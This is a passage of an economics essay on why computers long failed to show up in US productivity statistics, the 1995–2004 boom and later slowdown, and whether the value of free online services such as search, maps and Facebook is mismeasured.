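Timing is a harder problem for this explanation, because measurement was already poor before computers spread. In 1961, when new televisions, synthetic fabrics and drugs were appearing, an official review criticized price statistics for being slow to include new products and for missing improvements in quality. Measurement errors could explain the slowdown only if they grew suddenly around 1973. Triplett guessed that missing output would help explain the slowdown but was too small to resolve the puzzle, and the evidence favors him. Poor measurement probably did hide some of what computers achieved.

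### Waiting for firms to reorganize

David argued that computers, like electric motors in factories, would raise productivity only after firms had reorganized their work around them. The best evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003), which followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Measured over one year, computers' contribution to output growth was about what a normal return on the investment would produce. Measured over five to seven years, it was up to five times as large.

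One would expect that pattern if a firm buys computers in one year and spends the next several retraining staff, changing who makes decisions and dropping procedures designed for paper. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2012) describes such changes as investments in their own right that strongly influence what a firm gets from its computers. They would also explain why firms did not rush to buy more machines in the 1980s, since most of the cost came after the purchase.

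Multiplying the whole economy's gain by five would be a mistake, because it would imply that productivity from all other causes was falling. With a normal return, computers added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1991, so five times as much would be 0.8 points. The additional 0.64 points would have to be part of multifactor productivity growth, which was only 0.42% a year from 1980 to 1992. *Computers and Growth*, a study of 367 large firms from 1988 to 1992, raises the same problem. It linked computers to about one percentage point of growth a year in its sample, more than all other capital.

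Three explanations could reconcile the two. Large firms may have gained more than small ones. The long-run figure probably includes the gains from reorganization, which cost firms money that the study could not count. And some of a firm's gain may have come at the expense of its rivals. If one airline uses its computers to win passengers from another, its output rises but the industry's may not. Triplett gives the example of stock trading, where research found that better information changed who made money without increasing the total.

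In the firm data, the benefits of computers appear after five to seven years, a much shorter delay than the forty years between the first power stations and the manufacturing boom of the 1920s. Firms that bought computers in 1980 should therefore have seen the benefits by 1987, although many had hardly begun to use personal computers by then.

Triplett rejected the comparison with electricity because computing power had become cheaper much faster than electricity had, by more than 2,000-fold in about 45 years. He thought the rapid fall in price made firms replace their old calculating machines early, starting with the most valuable uses, and that each further fall added less valuable uses. As a graduate student, he had carried his punched cards to the computer center and waited for the machine, but by the 1990s he had a computer on his desk that sat idle until he needed it.

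This argument is strong for uses that firms already understood, but weaker for uses that nobody had invented yet or that required many other people to have computers first. The economist William Brainard pointed out that a network becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

### Wasted spending

Some critics thought firms had spent the money badly. Triplett collected examples, including a failed Internal Revenue Service project that cost more than $3 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1998 that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion, and that about half of all technology projects disappointed chief executives.

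Firms also kept throwing away machines that still worked. A personal computer from 1978 could carry out about 330,000 instructions a second, and one from 1994 about 150 million. New software required the new machines, but some operations ran more slowly than they had on the old ones. Staff then had to unlearn one set of commands and learn another. Triplett suspected that the time this took cost firms far more than the software itself, though their accounts rarely recorded it.

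These examples are hard to reconcile with an 81% return, but they don't refute it. Failed projects attract more press coverage than working payroll systems, and a few very successful systems could pay for many failures. Several other studies from the period did find that computers earned less than other investments. Still, to waste money on this scale, managers would have had to repeat the mistake for two decades while competing with firms that could have avoided it.

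National growth figures could not have shown who was right. Compared with a normal return on computers, output between 1987 and 1991 would have grown 0.16 percentage points a year more slowly if computers had produced nothing, and 0.19 points faster if they had earned an 81% return. The gap between these two cases is 0.35 points a year, about a fifth of the slowdown that puzzled Solow.

Computers' small share of income best explains why their effect was missing from the productivity statistics. This explanation holds whether or not businesses wasted money on computers, the benefits were delayed, or the statistics missed some of the output. In 1993, computers made up 2% of the value of American business equipment and buildings, compared with about 18% for railroads in 1890.

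The stock of computers grew at almost the same rate in the 1980s as in the 1970s, but its contribution more than doubled because computers' share of income tripled. Prices fell by 11 to 19% a year, and firms bought so many more machines that they spent a growing part of their budgets on them. If firms had used computers only for a few fixed tasks, that share should have shrunk. Still, it started near zero and peaked at 1.1% in 1989. With the stock growing by 27.6% a year, computers would have needed an income share of about 6.5%, eleven times what they had, to offset the whole slowdown in labor productivity.

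## The Internet and the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004

In 1994, Oliner and Sichel explained why computers had added so little to growth and said they expected no big pickup from computers in the years ahead. Productivity growth began to pick up about a year later. Output per hour in US nonfarm business grew by 1.6% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.7% a year from 1996 to 1999. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel credited information technology (computer hardware, software and communication equipment) with about two-thirds of the increase in the growth rate.

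The method was essentially the same as before, but the income shares and growth rates had both risen. The table shows contributions in percentage points of annual output growth.

| | Income share, 1991–95 | Income share, 1996–99 | Growth of stock, 1991–95 | Growth of stock, 1996–99 | Contribution, 1991–95 | Contribution, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4% | 1.8% | 17.5% | 36.0% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
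| Software | 1.9% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 13.1% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Communication equipment | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Hardware accounted for most of the difference, mainly because firms' stock of it was growing twice as fast. At these continuously compounded growth rates, the stock of computers doubled about every four years in the early 1990s and in just under two years after that. If hardware's income share had stayed at 1.4%, faster growth would still have raised its contribution to 0.50 points.

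Firms bought more computers because their prices fell faster. The quality-adjusted price of hardware dropped by 14.6% a year from 1990 to 1995 and by 27.7% a year from 1995 to 1999 (Stiroh 2001, *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*).

The rise in the income share is harder to interpret, because firms weren't devoting more of their spending to computers. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), Gordon reports that hardware stayed at around 1.3% of spending in the private economy. But under Oliner and Sichel's method, a computer must earn a higher return when computer prices fall faster. In 1997, a personal computer had to earn 68 cents a year for every dollar it was worth, made up of a net return of 4 cents, 30 cents to cover depreciation and 34 cents to cover the falling price of computers. This higher required return probably explains part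 of the rise in the income share.

By these figures, doubling the stock of computers raised output by about 0.7% between 1974 and 1990, 1.0% in the early 1990s and 1.2% in the late 1990s, which is far from proportional. The 1994 forecast failed because the doublings came twice as often and each raised output somewhat more.

### Using computers and making them

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published a version of Oliner and Sichel's breakdown in which productivity growth rose by 1.04 percentage points. Greater use of information technology contributed 0.45 points and greater efficiency in making it contributed 0.37, together nearly four-fifths of the rise. Oliner and Sichel's own figure of two-thirds is lower because they counted only the chips that went into computers.

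The 0.37 points came from a small industry that was improving extremely fast. Oliner and Sichel inferred its efficiency from prices. If chips keep getting cheaper while chip makers' costs do not fall, the chip makers must be producing more from the same inputs. From this, Oliner and Sichel estimated that multifactor productivity in chip making grew by 45% a year from 1996 to 1999, up from 23% in the early 1990s. Chip output was only 0.9% of business output, so these gains added about 0.41 points a year to growth (0.009 × 45%), compared with 0.13 points before.

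Weak demand during the economic crises in Asia and Latin America in 1997 and 1998 is another possible reason chip prices fell, but it seems unlikely. Weak demand would normally have reduced Intel's profit margin, which instead averaged 25% of sales from 1996 to 1999, up from 20% in the early 1990s.

Exponential growth in computing power raises the computer industry's measured output almost in proportion, because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. This increase has only a small effect on the output of the whole economy because the industry is small, and it is not evidence that buyers did anything useful with the computers.

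The 0.45 points from use are not direct evidence of that either, because growth accounting assumes that equipment earns what it costs. Stiroh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the extreme example of firms that invest heavily in equipment and never use it. Growth accounting would still show a contribution from the equipment, and the waste would appear as lower multifactor productivity.

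Other assumptions give very different results. Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, accounted for the disruption that new computers cause and calculated that hardware had lowered growth by 0.27 points a year from 1985 to 1998. His colleague Karl Whelan assumed that most computers stay fully productive until firms retire them, and calculated a gain of 0.82 points a year for 1996 to 1998. Stiroh counters that, on Kiley's view, the disruption should have been worst when firms were installing computers fastest, but productivity growth picked up during that period.

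### How much came from the Internet

Web browsers spread during the same years, and many people credited the Internet with the boom. Oliner and Sichel roughly estimated how much online commerce could have contributed by 1999. They took the highest estimates from a survey of the field, $112 billion of sales between businesses and $23 billion of sales to consumers. Books and CDs cost 9 to 16% less online than in ordinary stores, so they assumed that selling online used 10% fewer resources. That would have saved $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Over four years, this is about 0.05 percentage points a year, a twentieth of the rise in productivity growth.

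Even this may be too high, because online stores were selling below cost to attract customers. Amazon lost 44 cents for every dollar of sales in 1999, and eToys lost $1.10, according to press figures that Gordon cites.

The Internet also gave firms a reason to buy equipment, and the gains from that equipment are already part of the 0.45 points. Communication equipment accounts for only about 0.05 points and software for another 0.05. Almost all the rest came from computer hardware, and it is hard to know how much of it firms would have bought without the Internet.

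Gordon proposed an indirect test of whether the web had created a large new demand for computers. If it had, purchases should have grown faster after 1995 relative to the fall in prices. Each 1% fall in price went with a 1.11% rise in quantity from 1995 to 1999, slightly less than the 1.19% rise from 1987 to 1995 and well below the 1.96% rise from 1972 to 1987.

These figures make it hard to argue that the web, rather than cheaper chips, drove the surge in investment, but they don't show that the web had no effect. If the web had not supplied new uses for computers, firms might have run out of valuable ones sooner as prices fell twice as fast, and the response might have fallen well below 1.11%.

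Cheaper chips can't be the whole explanation either, because firms in other rich countries could buy them too. Most of those countries had no productivity revival, and research that Stiroh cites attributes this partly to lower investment in information technology. Investment was not enough by itself, however. In *What's New About the New Economy?* (2001), Bosworth and Triplett report estimates for 1990 to 1996, just before the American boom:

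| Country | Growth in labor productivity, % a year | Contribution of information technology, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| United Kingdom | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Germany | 2.1 | 0.19 |

The two countries that gained most from information technology had slower productivity growth than the two that gained least. Other factors affected productivity growth in these economies more than computers did.

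### Which industries sped up

Stiroh compared 61 industries to see whether those that used computers most were the ones that improved, which national totals can't show. Productivity growth rose in 38 of them between 1987–95 and 1995–99, and the average rise was 1.09 percentage points. Of ten broad sectors, productivity growth slowed only in agriculture and mining, which together made up 2.5% of GDP.

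Growth rose by about one percentage point more in industries that used information technology intensively than in the others. Stiroh also calculated how much each group contributed to the rise in national productivity growth:

- The 26 industries that used information technology most intensively contributed 0.66 points.
- The two industries that made it contributed 0.16 points.
- The remaining 33 industries contributed 0.08 points.

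Stiroh's comparison is better evidence than growth accounting that using computers raised productivity, because its result could have contradicted that claim. Stiroh also found that industries that built up their equipment quickly in the early 1990s had faster productivity growth in the late 1990s, even after he allowed for their earlier productivity growth. This makes it less likely that the link arose only because successful industries bought more computers.

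His results also count against the idea that firms used computers mainly to take customers from their rivals, since such gains would cancel out within an industry.

The study has two weaknesses. Stiroh's figures on equipment ended in 1996, so he could not relate productivity to most of the investment during the boom. Two of the four industries with unusual results were in finance, where the apparent gains may come from how statisticians measure output.

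Economists usually date the boom from the end of 1995. Stiroh used statistical methods to look for the point at which productivity growth changed and arrived at the third quarter of that year, but the evidence for a break was weak. In nonfarm business, a change that large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the underlying growth rate had stayed the same. In early 2001, economists still could not be sure that the boom was more than a few good years.

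### Gordon's dissent

Gordon thought that much of the boom was temporary and that the lasting part came almost entirely from making and buying computers. Bosworth and Triplett compared his estimates with those of Oliner and Sichel, the President's Council of Economic Advisers, and Dale Jorgenson and Stiroh, who had written an earlier study together. The table shows how much productivity growth rose above its 1973 to 1995 rate, in percentage points a year. It leaves out small effects from changes in the workforce.

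| | Total rise | Business cycle | More capital per worker | Efficiency in making information technology | Efficiency elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 0.9 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Oliner and Sichel | 1.2 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gordon | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The estimates are close in the two columns that involve computers most directly. Gordon attributed the rest of the rise to the business cycle, while the others attributed it to greater efficiency throughout the economy.

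Gordon subtracted part of the productivity gain as a temporary effect of the business cycle. American output was growing unsustainably fast, with unemployment down from 5.6% in 1995 to 4.2% in 1999. When sales grow unusually fast, firms at first get more work out of their existing staff, so output per hour rises for a while. He estimated that hours worked eventually change by only about three-quarters as much as output.

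After that subtraction, almost none of the acceleration was left in the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing, the sector that makes computers, chips, machinery and cars. In the version of the estimates that Stiroh examined, productivity growth outside that sector had risen by 0.86 percentage points. Gordon attributed 0.63 points to the business cycle, 0.14 to changes in how statisticians measured prices and 0.05 to a more skilled workforce, which left 0.04. By the usual formula, the additional capital should have contributed 0.33 points, so either multifactor productivity growth had slowed by 0.29 points in most of the economy or the new computers were yielding almost no return.

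This conclusion depended heavily on the size of the cyclical correction. If unemployment could have stayed at 4.5% without causing inflation, instead of the 5.0% that Gordon assumed, another 0.11 points would have counted as trend rather than cyclical. His estimate of the lasting improvement in the whole economy also rose as new data came in, from 0.3 points in 1999 to 0.5 and then about 0.6.

#### Limited time and duplicated effort

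Gordon also suggested that so much equipment might have achieved so little because computing power grows exponentially while people's time is fixed. His own computer was 60 times as fast as the one he had bought in 1983 and had 100 times the memory. By the official price index, it represented almost 30 times as much capital, but he could not type or think any faster. In word processing, the big gain came from the earliest machines, which let people revise a page without retyping it.

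He thought the Internet faced the same limit. An hour on the web usually replaced an hour of television or a trip to the library, so the benefit was only the difference between the two. Online sales also duplicated existing efforts. Barnes & Noble built a website to defend itself against Amazon but kept its stores open, and mail-order firms still printed catalogs. Each delivery truck still needed a driver. Some online activity reduced output at work, since people spent more than twice as much time online at the office as at home, and one games retailer took 65% of its orders between nine and five on weekdays.

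The point about time is convincing for work that requires someone at a keyboard, but it applies much less to a computer that reorders a store's stock automatically. Gordon accepted that better links between firms and their suppliers could save labor and paperwork, but he saw no sign of such savings outside durable manufacturing.

### The boom and the slowdown

Later data settled part of the dispute. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel extended the accounts to 2012. The first row of the table is in percent a year, and the others are in percentage points.

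| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labor productivity | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Use of information technology | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Efficiency in making information technology | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total from information technology | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Other capital | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Changes in the workforce | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Efficiency in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

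The boom outlasted the recession of 2001, which should have ended it if half of it had been cyclical. Average productivity growth over the nine years to 2004 was higher than the 2.7% that Oliner and Sichel had measured for the first four. If the two sets of figures are comparable, growth must have been around 3.4% a year from 2000 to 2004.

The boom also reached well beyond durable manufacturing. Efficiency in the rest of business contributed 0.77 points more than before. Durable manufacturing made up only 12% of the economy, so its multifactor productivity growth would have had to rise by more than six percentage points a year to produce that gain alone.

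Gordon was therefore wrong about the role of the business cycle and probably wrong that the revival was narrow. He was right that online commerce had contributed little by 2000 and that much of the gain came from making chips and computers. His claim that the greatest benefits of computers lay in the past fits the years after 2004 better than the years just before.

The same table weakens Oliner and Sichel's conclusion in 2000 that information technology accounted for most of the rise in productivity growth. Information technology's contribution rose by 0.73 percentage points, about half of the total rise of 1.50. Nearly all the rest came from greater efficiency in industries that don't make information technology, and the accounts cannot show how much of that gain was due to computers.

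Bosworth and Triplett thought computers probably had little to do with the growth in multifactor productivity, since correct statistics would count what computers produce as a return on the investment. As an example of what does raise it, they described a machine-tool factory that had always assembled its products on the third floor. As the machines got bigger, workers had more and more trouble getting them downstairs. Someone suggested sending the materials up first and finishing the assembly on the ground floor, and output per hour rose immediately. If an employee had the idea and was not paid its full value, the gain is multifactor productivity.

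But many improvements of this kind need computers. A retailer that can track every item with computers may be able to close half its warehouses. In the accounts, only a normal return on those computers counts as their contribution, and any further gain counts as multifactor productivity. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that firms gained most from computers five to seven years after buying them, so some of the efficiency gains of 1995 to 2004 may have come from computers bought around 1990.

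After 2004, productivity growth returned to its earlier rate of 1.56% a year. Nine years of faster growth had left output per hour about 14% above the old trend, and the gap then stopped widening, which makes the boom a clear example of a level effect.

#### Why the slowdown was not just the financial crisis

Byrne and colleagues point out that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008. They cite the economist John Fernald, who tracked productivity before, during and after the recession and was among those who found that its growth had slowed in the mid-2000s. The crisis may have prolonged the slowdown by discouraging investment, but it can't have started it.

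The growth accounts support this view. A recession can lower measured productivity if workers and machines stand idle. But Byrne and colleagues estimate that changes in how intensively firms used workers and machines added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2004 to 2012, so the slowdown would have been worse without them.

Forecasters were slow to notice that the boom had ended. Around 2007, projections of productivity growth by official and private economists still averaged 2.3% a year, close to the historical average. By 2013, the average projection had fallen to 1.9%. In 1994, Oliner and Sichel had similarly failed to foresee the acceleration.

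Information technology accounts for 0.86 points of the 1.50-point slowdown. About half of the 0.86 came from smaller gains in making the equipment, partly because American companies moved much of their production abroad. The share of business output from making computers, chips and communication equipment fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. Many of these companies kept designing their products in the United States, but official figures often count them as wholesalers, so their progress does not appear under information technology.

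The other half came from smaller gains in using the equipment, which are hard to attribute to factories moving abroad. The contribution from using hardware fell from 0.38 points to 0.12, below the 0.18 of 1974 to 1995.

### Whether chips stopped improving

The smaller contribution might mean that computing power was growing more slowly, as official chip prices suggested. The government's price index for microprocessors, the main chips in computers, fell by about 50% a year from the late 1990s to 2007. The decline then slowed every year, and in 2012 the index barely fell.

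Byrne and colleagues thought the index was misleading. Intel used to cut the list price of a chip when a better one arrived, but by the late 2000s it often left the old price unchanged. Few buyers would pay full price for an outdated chip, so Intel was probably giving discounts that didn't appear on the list. Byrne and colleagues therefore used only each chip's launch price and related it to the chip's performance on standard tests. The Federal Reserve's index, which uses these results, shows prices falling by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011.

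The new measure was preliminary and covered only Intel, but engineering data also show that progress continued. Chip makers track progress by how long they take to shrink a chip's smallest feature by 30%, which halves the area a component needs.

| Period | Years per 30% shrink, whole industry |
|---|---|
| 1969–1993 | 3.0 |
| 1993–2003 | 1.9 |
| 2003–2012 | 2.3 |

However, making chips faster was harder than making them smaller. Raising the speed of a single processor produced too much heat, so from 2006 Intel increased speed more slowly and put several processors on each chip. On tests that imitate users' tasks, the performance of Intel's chips grew by about 30% a year from 2001 to 2012, a substantial rate but slower than in the 1990s.

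When prices fall by 36% a year, performance per dollar doubles about every 19 months, compared with every 12 months when prices fall by 50%. Measured in doublings per year, progress slowed by roughly a third, although the two price indexes are not strictly comparable. Computing power per dollar was still growing exponentially, but over about the same period information technology's measured contribution to productivity growth fell by 57%.

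These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that more powerful computers bring ever faster growth. The machines of 2012 were far more powerful than those of 1995 but contributed less to growth. Their contribution roughly followed the pace of improvement. It doubled when chips began to improve faster and fell back when progress returned to roughly its normal rate. A constant income share would produce this pattern.

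Software is the largest part of investment in information technology, and its quality is very hard to measure. The official price of custom software has risen, while studies of packaged software find large price declines after adjusting for quality. If custom software improved at a similar rate, information technology contributed more to productivity growth than the official accounts show. But the error would have to be much larger after 2004 than before to explain the fall in productivity growth.

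Byrne and colleagues saw continued progress in chips as a reason for optimism. Their baseline projection was productivity growth of 1.8% a year, and their optimistic one was about 2.5%. The difference comes mostly from an assumption about the rest of the economy. Faster progress in making information technology adds only 0.08 percentage points directly. Another 0.27 points come from assuming that this progress would help raise multifactor productivity growth in other industries from 0.34% to 0.62% a year, and about 0.31 points come from the investment that both changes would encourage. Actual growth from 2007 to 2019 was 1.5% a year, below even their baseline.

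## Smartphones and free online services

Measured productivity growth fell by about half after 2004, while smartphones, social networks and free online maps became part of daily life. Several economists concluded that the statistics missed much of what people gained. If they were right, growth in computing power may have changed society much more in those years than the productivity figures suggest.

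### How fast new products spread

People who think change is speeding up often point to how quickly new products reach most homes. The table's radio and television figures come from ITIF, and its broadband figures come from Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016).

| Product | Period | Share of American households | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
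| Radio | 1925–1935 | 10% to 68% | 5.8 points |
| Television | First eight years on sale | 0 to 50% | 6.3 points |
| Broadband Internet | 2004–2015 | 12% to 80% | 6.2 points |

The three spread at nearly the same pace. The broadband row is the least certain. Many homes already had dial-up in 2004, so part of the rise came from homes upgrading. The 12% comes from the OECD, which often counts subscriptions per person, so the share of households may have been higher.

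Syverson counts smartphones among the fastest-spreading technologies since 2004. Their spread is hard to compare with radio's, because a family shares a radio but each person carries a phone, and many smartphone buyers were replacing an older mobile phone.

Differences in income make comparisons across a century misleading. ITIF points out that most Americans had low incomes when the telephone came on the market, so its slow spread is weak evidence of how much they wanted one. Today, even poor households can afford many new gadgets soon after the first buyers. Radio spread as fast in a decade as broadband did, even though half of that decade fell in the Great Depression, so adjusting for income would make radio's spread look faster. Many recent products have also spread slowly. Home robots went on sale in 2002, fitness trackers in 2007 and consumer 3D printers in 2010, and all were still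 far from reaching half of American homes in 2019.

Speed of adoption is a poor guide to a product's importance, because each household is counted once however much the product changes life there. Electric light had reached only 3% of American homes by 1899 and spread far more slowly than radio or television, both of which came to depend on electricity.

ITIF prefers to look at the growth of whole industries. American electric utilities produced 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926, doubling about every five years. The number of registered motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926. But any successful product starts near zero and grows enormously, so these figures don't measure importance either.

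### What people would need to be paid

Economists have tried to measure the value of free services by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. In the best-known study, published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered large numbers of people online a choice between keeping a service and being paid to go without it for a set period. The sum offered varied from person to person, and the median value is the sum that half of them would accept. According to MIT Sloan, Brynjolfsson's business school at the time, the median user would need $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps.

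The amount for search alone is 42% of average disposable income, which Syverson puts at $42,100 per American in 2015. In Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), an economist who had read an earlier version of the study found the search figure hard to believe. He said digital maps were worth close to zero to him, mostly because he didn't know how to use them.

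The sums may not measure what people gain, for three reasons. Most of the answers were hypothetical. Respondents also named the amount they would accept, which their income doesn't limit, and few could pay $17,530 a year for a search engine. Finally, many people need email and search to do their jobs, so their answers probably include wages already counted in GDP.

A later experiment by Brynjolfsson and others ranked ten online services by how willing people were to stop using them for a month. Stanford's business school reports that people valued Google Search most, ahead of meeting friends in person, while Facebook came somewhere in the middle. People may really prefer a month without seeing friends to a month without a search engine, but they may also find it hard to imagine either. Meta, which owns Facebook, was a partner in the study.

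Total consumer surplus depends on the mean valuation, which can be far above the median. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to AI chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* and found a mean of $124.50 a month and a median of $11.40. A minority of users with very high valuations therefore accounts for most of the total.

### The size of the gap

Syverson calculated how much the statistics would have to be missing for the slowdown to be an illusion. Using a measure of labor productivity that covers the whole economy, he found that growth from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015 was 0.324 percentage points a quarter lower than from 1995 to 2004. Over 43 quarters this compounds to

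1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15

Without the slowdown, output in 2015 would have been 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per American. Other reasonable methods gave between $2.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion. The gap widened as the slowdown continued, and by 2018 Syverson put it at $4 trillion, or $12,000 per person, in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018).

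Only benefits that arose after 2004 can account for this gap. In 2004, people already got more value from their televisions, telephones and search engines than they paid for, and GDP has never included that surplus.

### Whether free services could fill it

Most of these services require Internet access, so Syverson used estimates of what access is worth to its users. Four studies of broadband demand, updated to 2015, gave a consumer surplus of between $17 billion and $132 billion a year, less than 5% of the gap.

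A fifth estimate is much larger because it counts the time people spend online as well as the money. Syverson valued each American's 10.8 daily hours of leisure at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, which comes to $86,300 a year. Adding disposable income brings the total to $128,400. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow had estimated that the Internet could be worth up to 3% of this kind of total, or about $3,850 per person. For everyone with broadband in 2015, that comes to $990 billion. Subtracting the equivalent figure for 2004 leaves about $850 billion (Syverson gives $842 billion), which is still less than a third of the gap.

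However, Syverson applied the same 3% in both years, so his estimate grows only because more people had access and leaves out any increase in the Internet's usefulness to those who already had it. Smartphones, video and social networks may well have raised the percentage. The benefit in 2015 would have had to be about $11,000 per person with broadband, or 8.6% of income including leisure, to fill the whole gap.

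The sums from the choice experiments are large enough to cover the gap. If each of about 250 million American adults valued search at the median, it would be worth $4.4 trillion a year. But Americans already had search engines and email in 2004, so only the increase in their value since then would count. Google Maps is newer, and at the median value digital maps would be worth about $0.9 trillion, a third of the gap. The gain was smaller than that because people already had paper maps and earlier mapping websites.

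Estimates of consumer surplus therefore can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how far one trusts the surveys. Syverson also used three tests that don't depend on them:

- Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 rich countries, by 1.2 percentage points a year on average, and countries where more homes had broadband did not slow more.
- The industries that make and run digital technology produced only 7.7% of GDP in 2004. Their real output grew by 64% by 2015, and to account for all the missing output it would have had to grow by 380% (Syverson's text gives 440%, apparently a slip).
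- If firms paid workers to make products that they then gave away, national income should have risen above measured output. It did exceed output after 2004, but the difference had opened in 1998, during the boom, and the extra income went to profits.

The country comparison is less decisive than it seems, because it covers only 25 countries and its margin of error allows for a difference of about 0.3 percentage points a year between a country with typical broadband use and one well above average. The industry figures mainly show how large the claim is. The income test is weak because advertisers pay for most free services, so the workers' wages have a matching expense elsewhere in the accounts.

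Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) provide stronger evidence in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* They found that multifactor productivity growth had slowed in about two-thirds of industries, especially in wholesale and retail trade and other industries whose output statisticians measure relatively well. Unmeasured benefits from Facebook can't explain why the efficiency of shops and warehouses grew more slowly than before.

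### Market output and people's own time

Byrne and colleagues also argue that most of the benefit of free services doesn't belong in productivity figures. As with washing machines, GDP counts what people buy but not the time they spend using it, and an evening on YouTube mainly takes the viewer's time. The viewer may enjoy it more than anything available in 2004, but this doesn't mean American businesses produce more per hour of work.

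Statisticians could still count free online services as something that users buy by watching advertisements, and value them at what they cost to provide, which advertising revenue pays for. Counting all advertising-funded media this way, old and new, would raise the level of US GDP by about 0.5% and its annual growth rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy.

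Valuing the time people spend on free online services gives a larger estimate of their benefit. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh that the yearly gains from free services between 2002 and 2011 were equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of business productivity growth. The slowdown that Byrne and colleagues were trying to explain was about 1.75 points.

Free services can lower measured output while making people better off. Someone who replaces international phone calls with WhatsApp spends less and may talk more, but the statistics mostly record the lower spending. Tax software has similarly replaced some of the work of paid tax preparers with unpaid work by taxpayers.

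This argument is convincing on whether businesses became more productive, but it leaves open whether people's lives changed more than the figures show. Byrne and colleagues accept that market productivity may have become a less reliable guide to well-being.

### Unmeasured gains before 2004

Measurement errors can explain this slowdown, like that of the 1970s, only if the errors grew, and Byrne and colleagues list many benefits that the statistics missed in earlier periods. Officials added video recorders and cell phones to the consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by about 80%, so the index missed most of the fall. Broadcast television was free to viewers long before YouTube. Home appliances saved hours of housework, which the statistics did not count, and so helped many more women take paid work.

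In the 1990s, an official commission estimated that the statistics missed at least 0.5 percentage points a year of improvement from new goods and better quality. If the error was 0.5 points before 2004, it would have had to rise to about 2.25 points afterwards to explain the whole slowdown. Online trade was also producing unmeasured gains during the boom. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that eBay users gained about $7 billion in consumer surplus in 2003.

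Errors in the official price indexes for computers distorted US GDP more before 2004 than after. The indexes for some types of equipment became less accurate after 2004, but by then the United States was making much less of that equipment. When Byrne and colleagues corrected for everything they could quantify, including software, Internet access and online shopping, the slowdown in labor productivity became slightly larger.

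The productivity slowdown was therefore almost certainly real. People may still have gained a great deal from using free services in their spare time, unless they misjudge what the services do for them.

### Services that users might be better off without

Measuring welfare by consumer surplus assumes that people know what is good for them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on Facebook users in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked 2,844 American users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They then randomly selected some of these users to deactivate their accounts and checked that they had done so.

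The people who left Facebook spent less time online overall, including on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported being happier, knew less about the news, and held less polarized political views. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than before and asked for less money to give it up again.

The fall in users' asking price suggests that many had overestimated what Facebook was worth to them, perhaps out of habit. In the published paper, Allcott and colleagues warn that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. In an earlier abstract, they also wrote that even the lower valuations implied a substantial surplus. Users may have good reasons to pay for something that doesn't make them happier, such as keeping up with the news.

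Stanford Magazine reports that the researchers recruited people who were willing to deactivate Facebook, so the sample probably left out some of its keenest users. It also left out light users, since everyone had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on the site.

Each participant left while most of their friends stayed. A student who quits Instagram alone may miss invitations and jokes that everyone else has seen, but would avoid this loss if the whole college quit. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied the difference between quitting alone and quitting together through experiments in which college students made choices about TikTok and Instagram with real consequences.

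Suppose a student would need $40 to leave a platform alone but would pay $15 for everyone, including her, to leave. The usual measure records a surplus of $40. Yet she would be $15 better off if the platform didn't exist, and much of the $40 is compensation for being left out while others use the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern on both platforms, with welfare positive by the usual measure but negative once they counted the harm to people who don't use a platform that others do. In the 2023 version, they reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

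The results come from students, who depend on their peers' company more than most adults do. They also apply poorly to maps or search, because someone who uses a paper map loses little when others use their phones. But they undermine estimates that treat all online services alike. The median user in the 2018 version of Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers's study asked for $40 to $50 a month to give up Facebook, and some unknown part of that sum may be compensation for being left out.

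### Total change without a single measure

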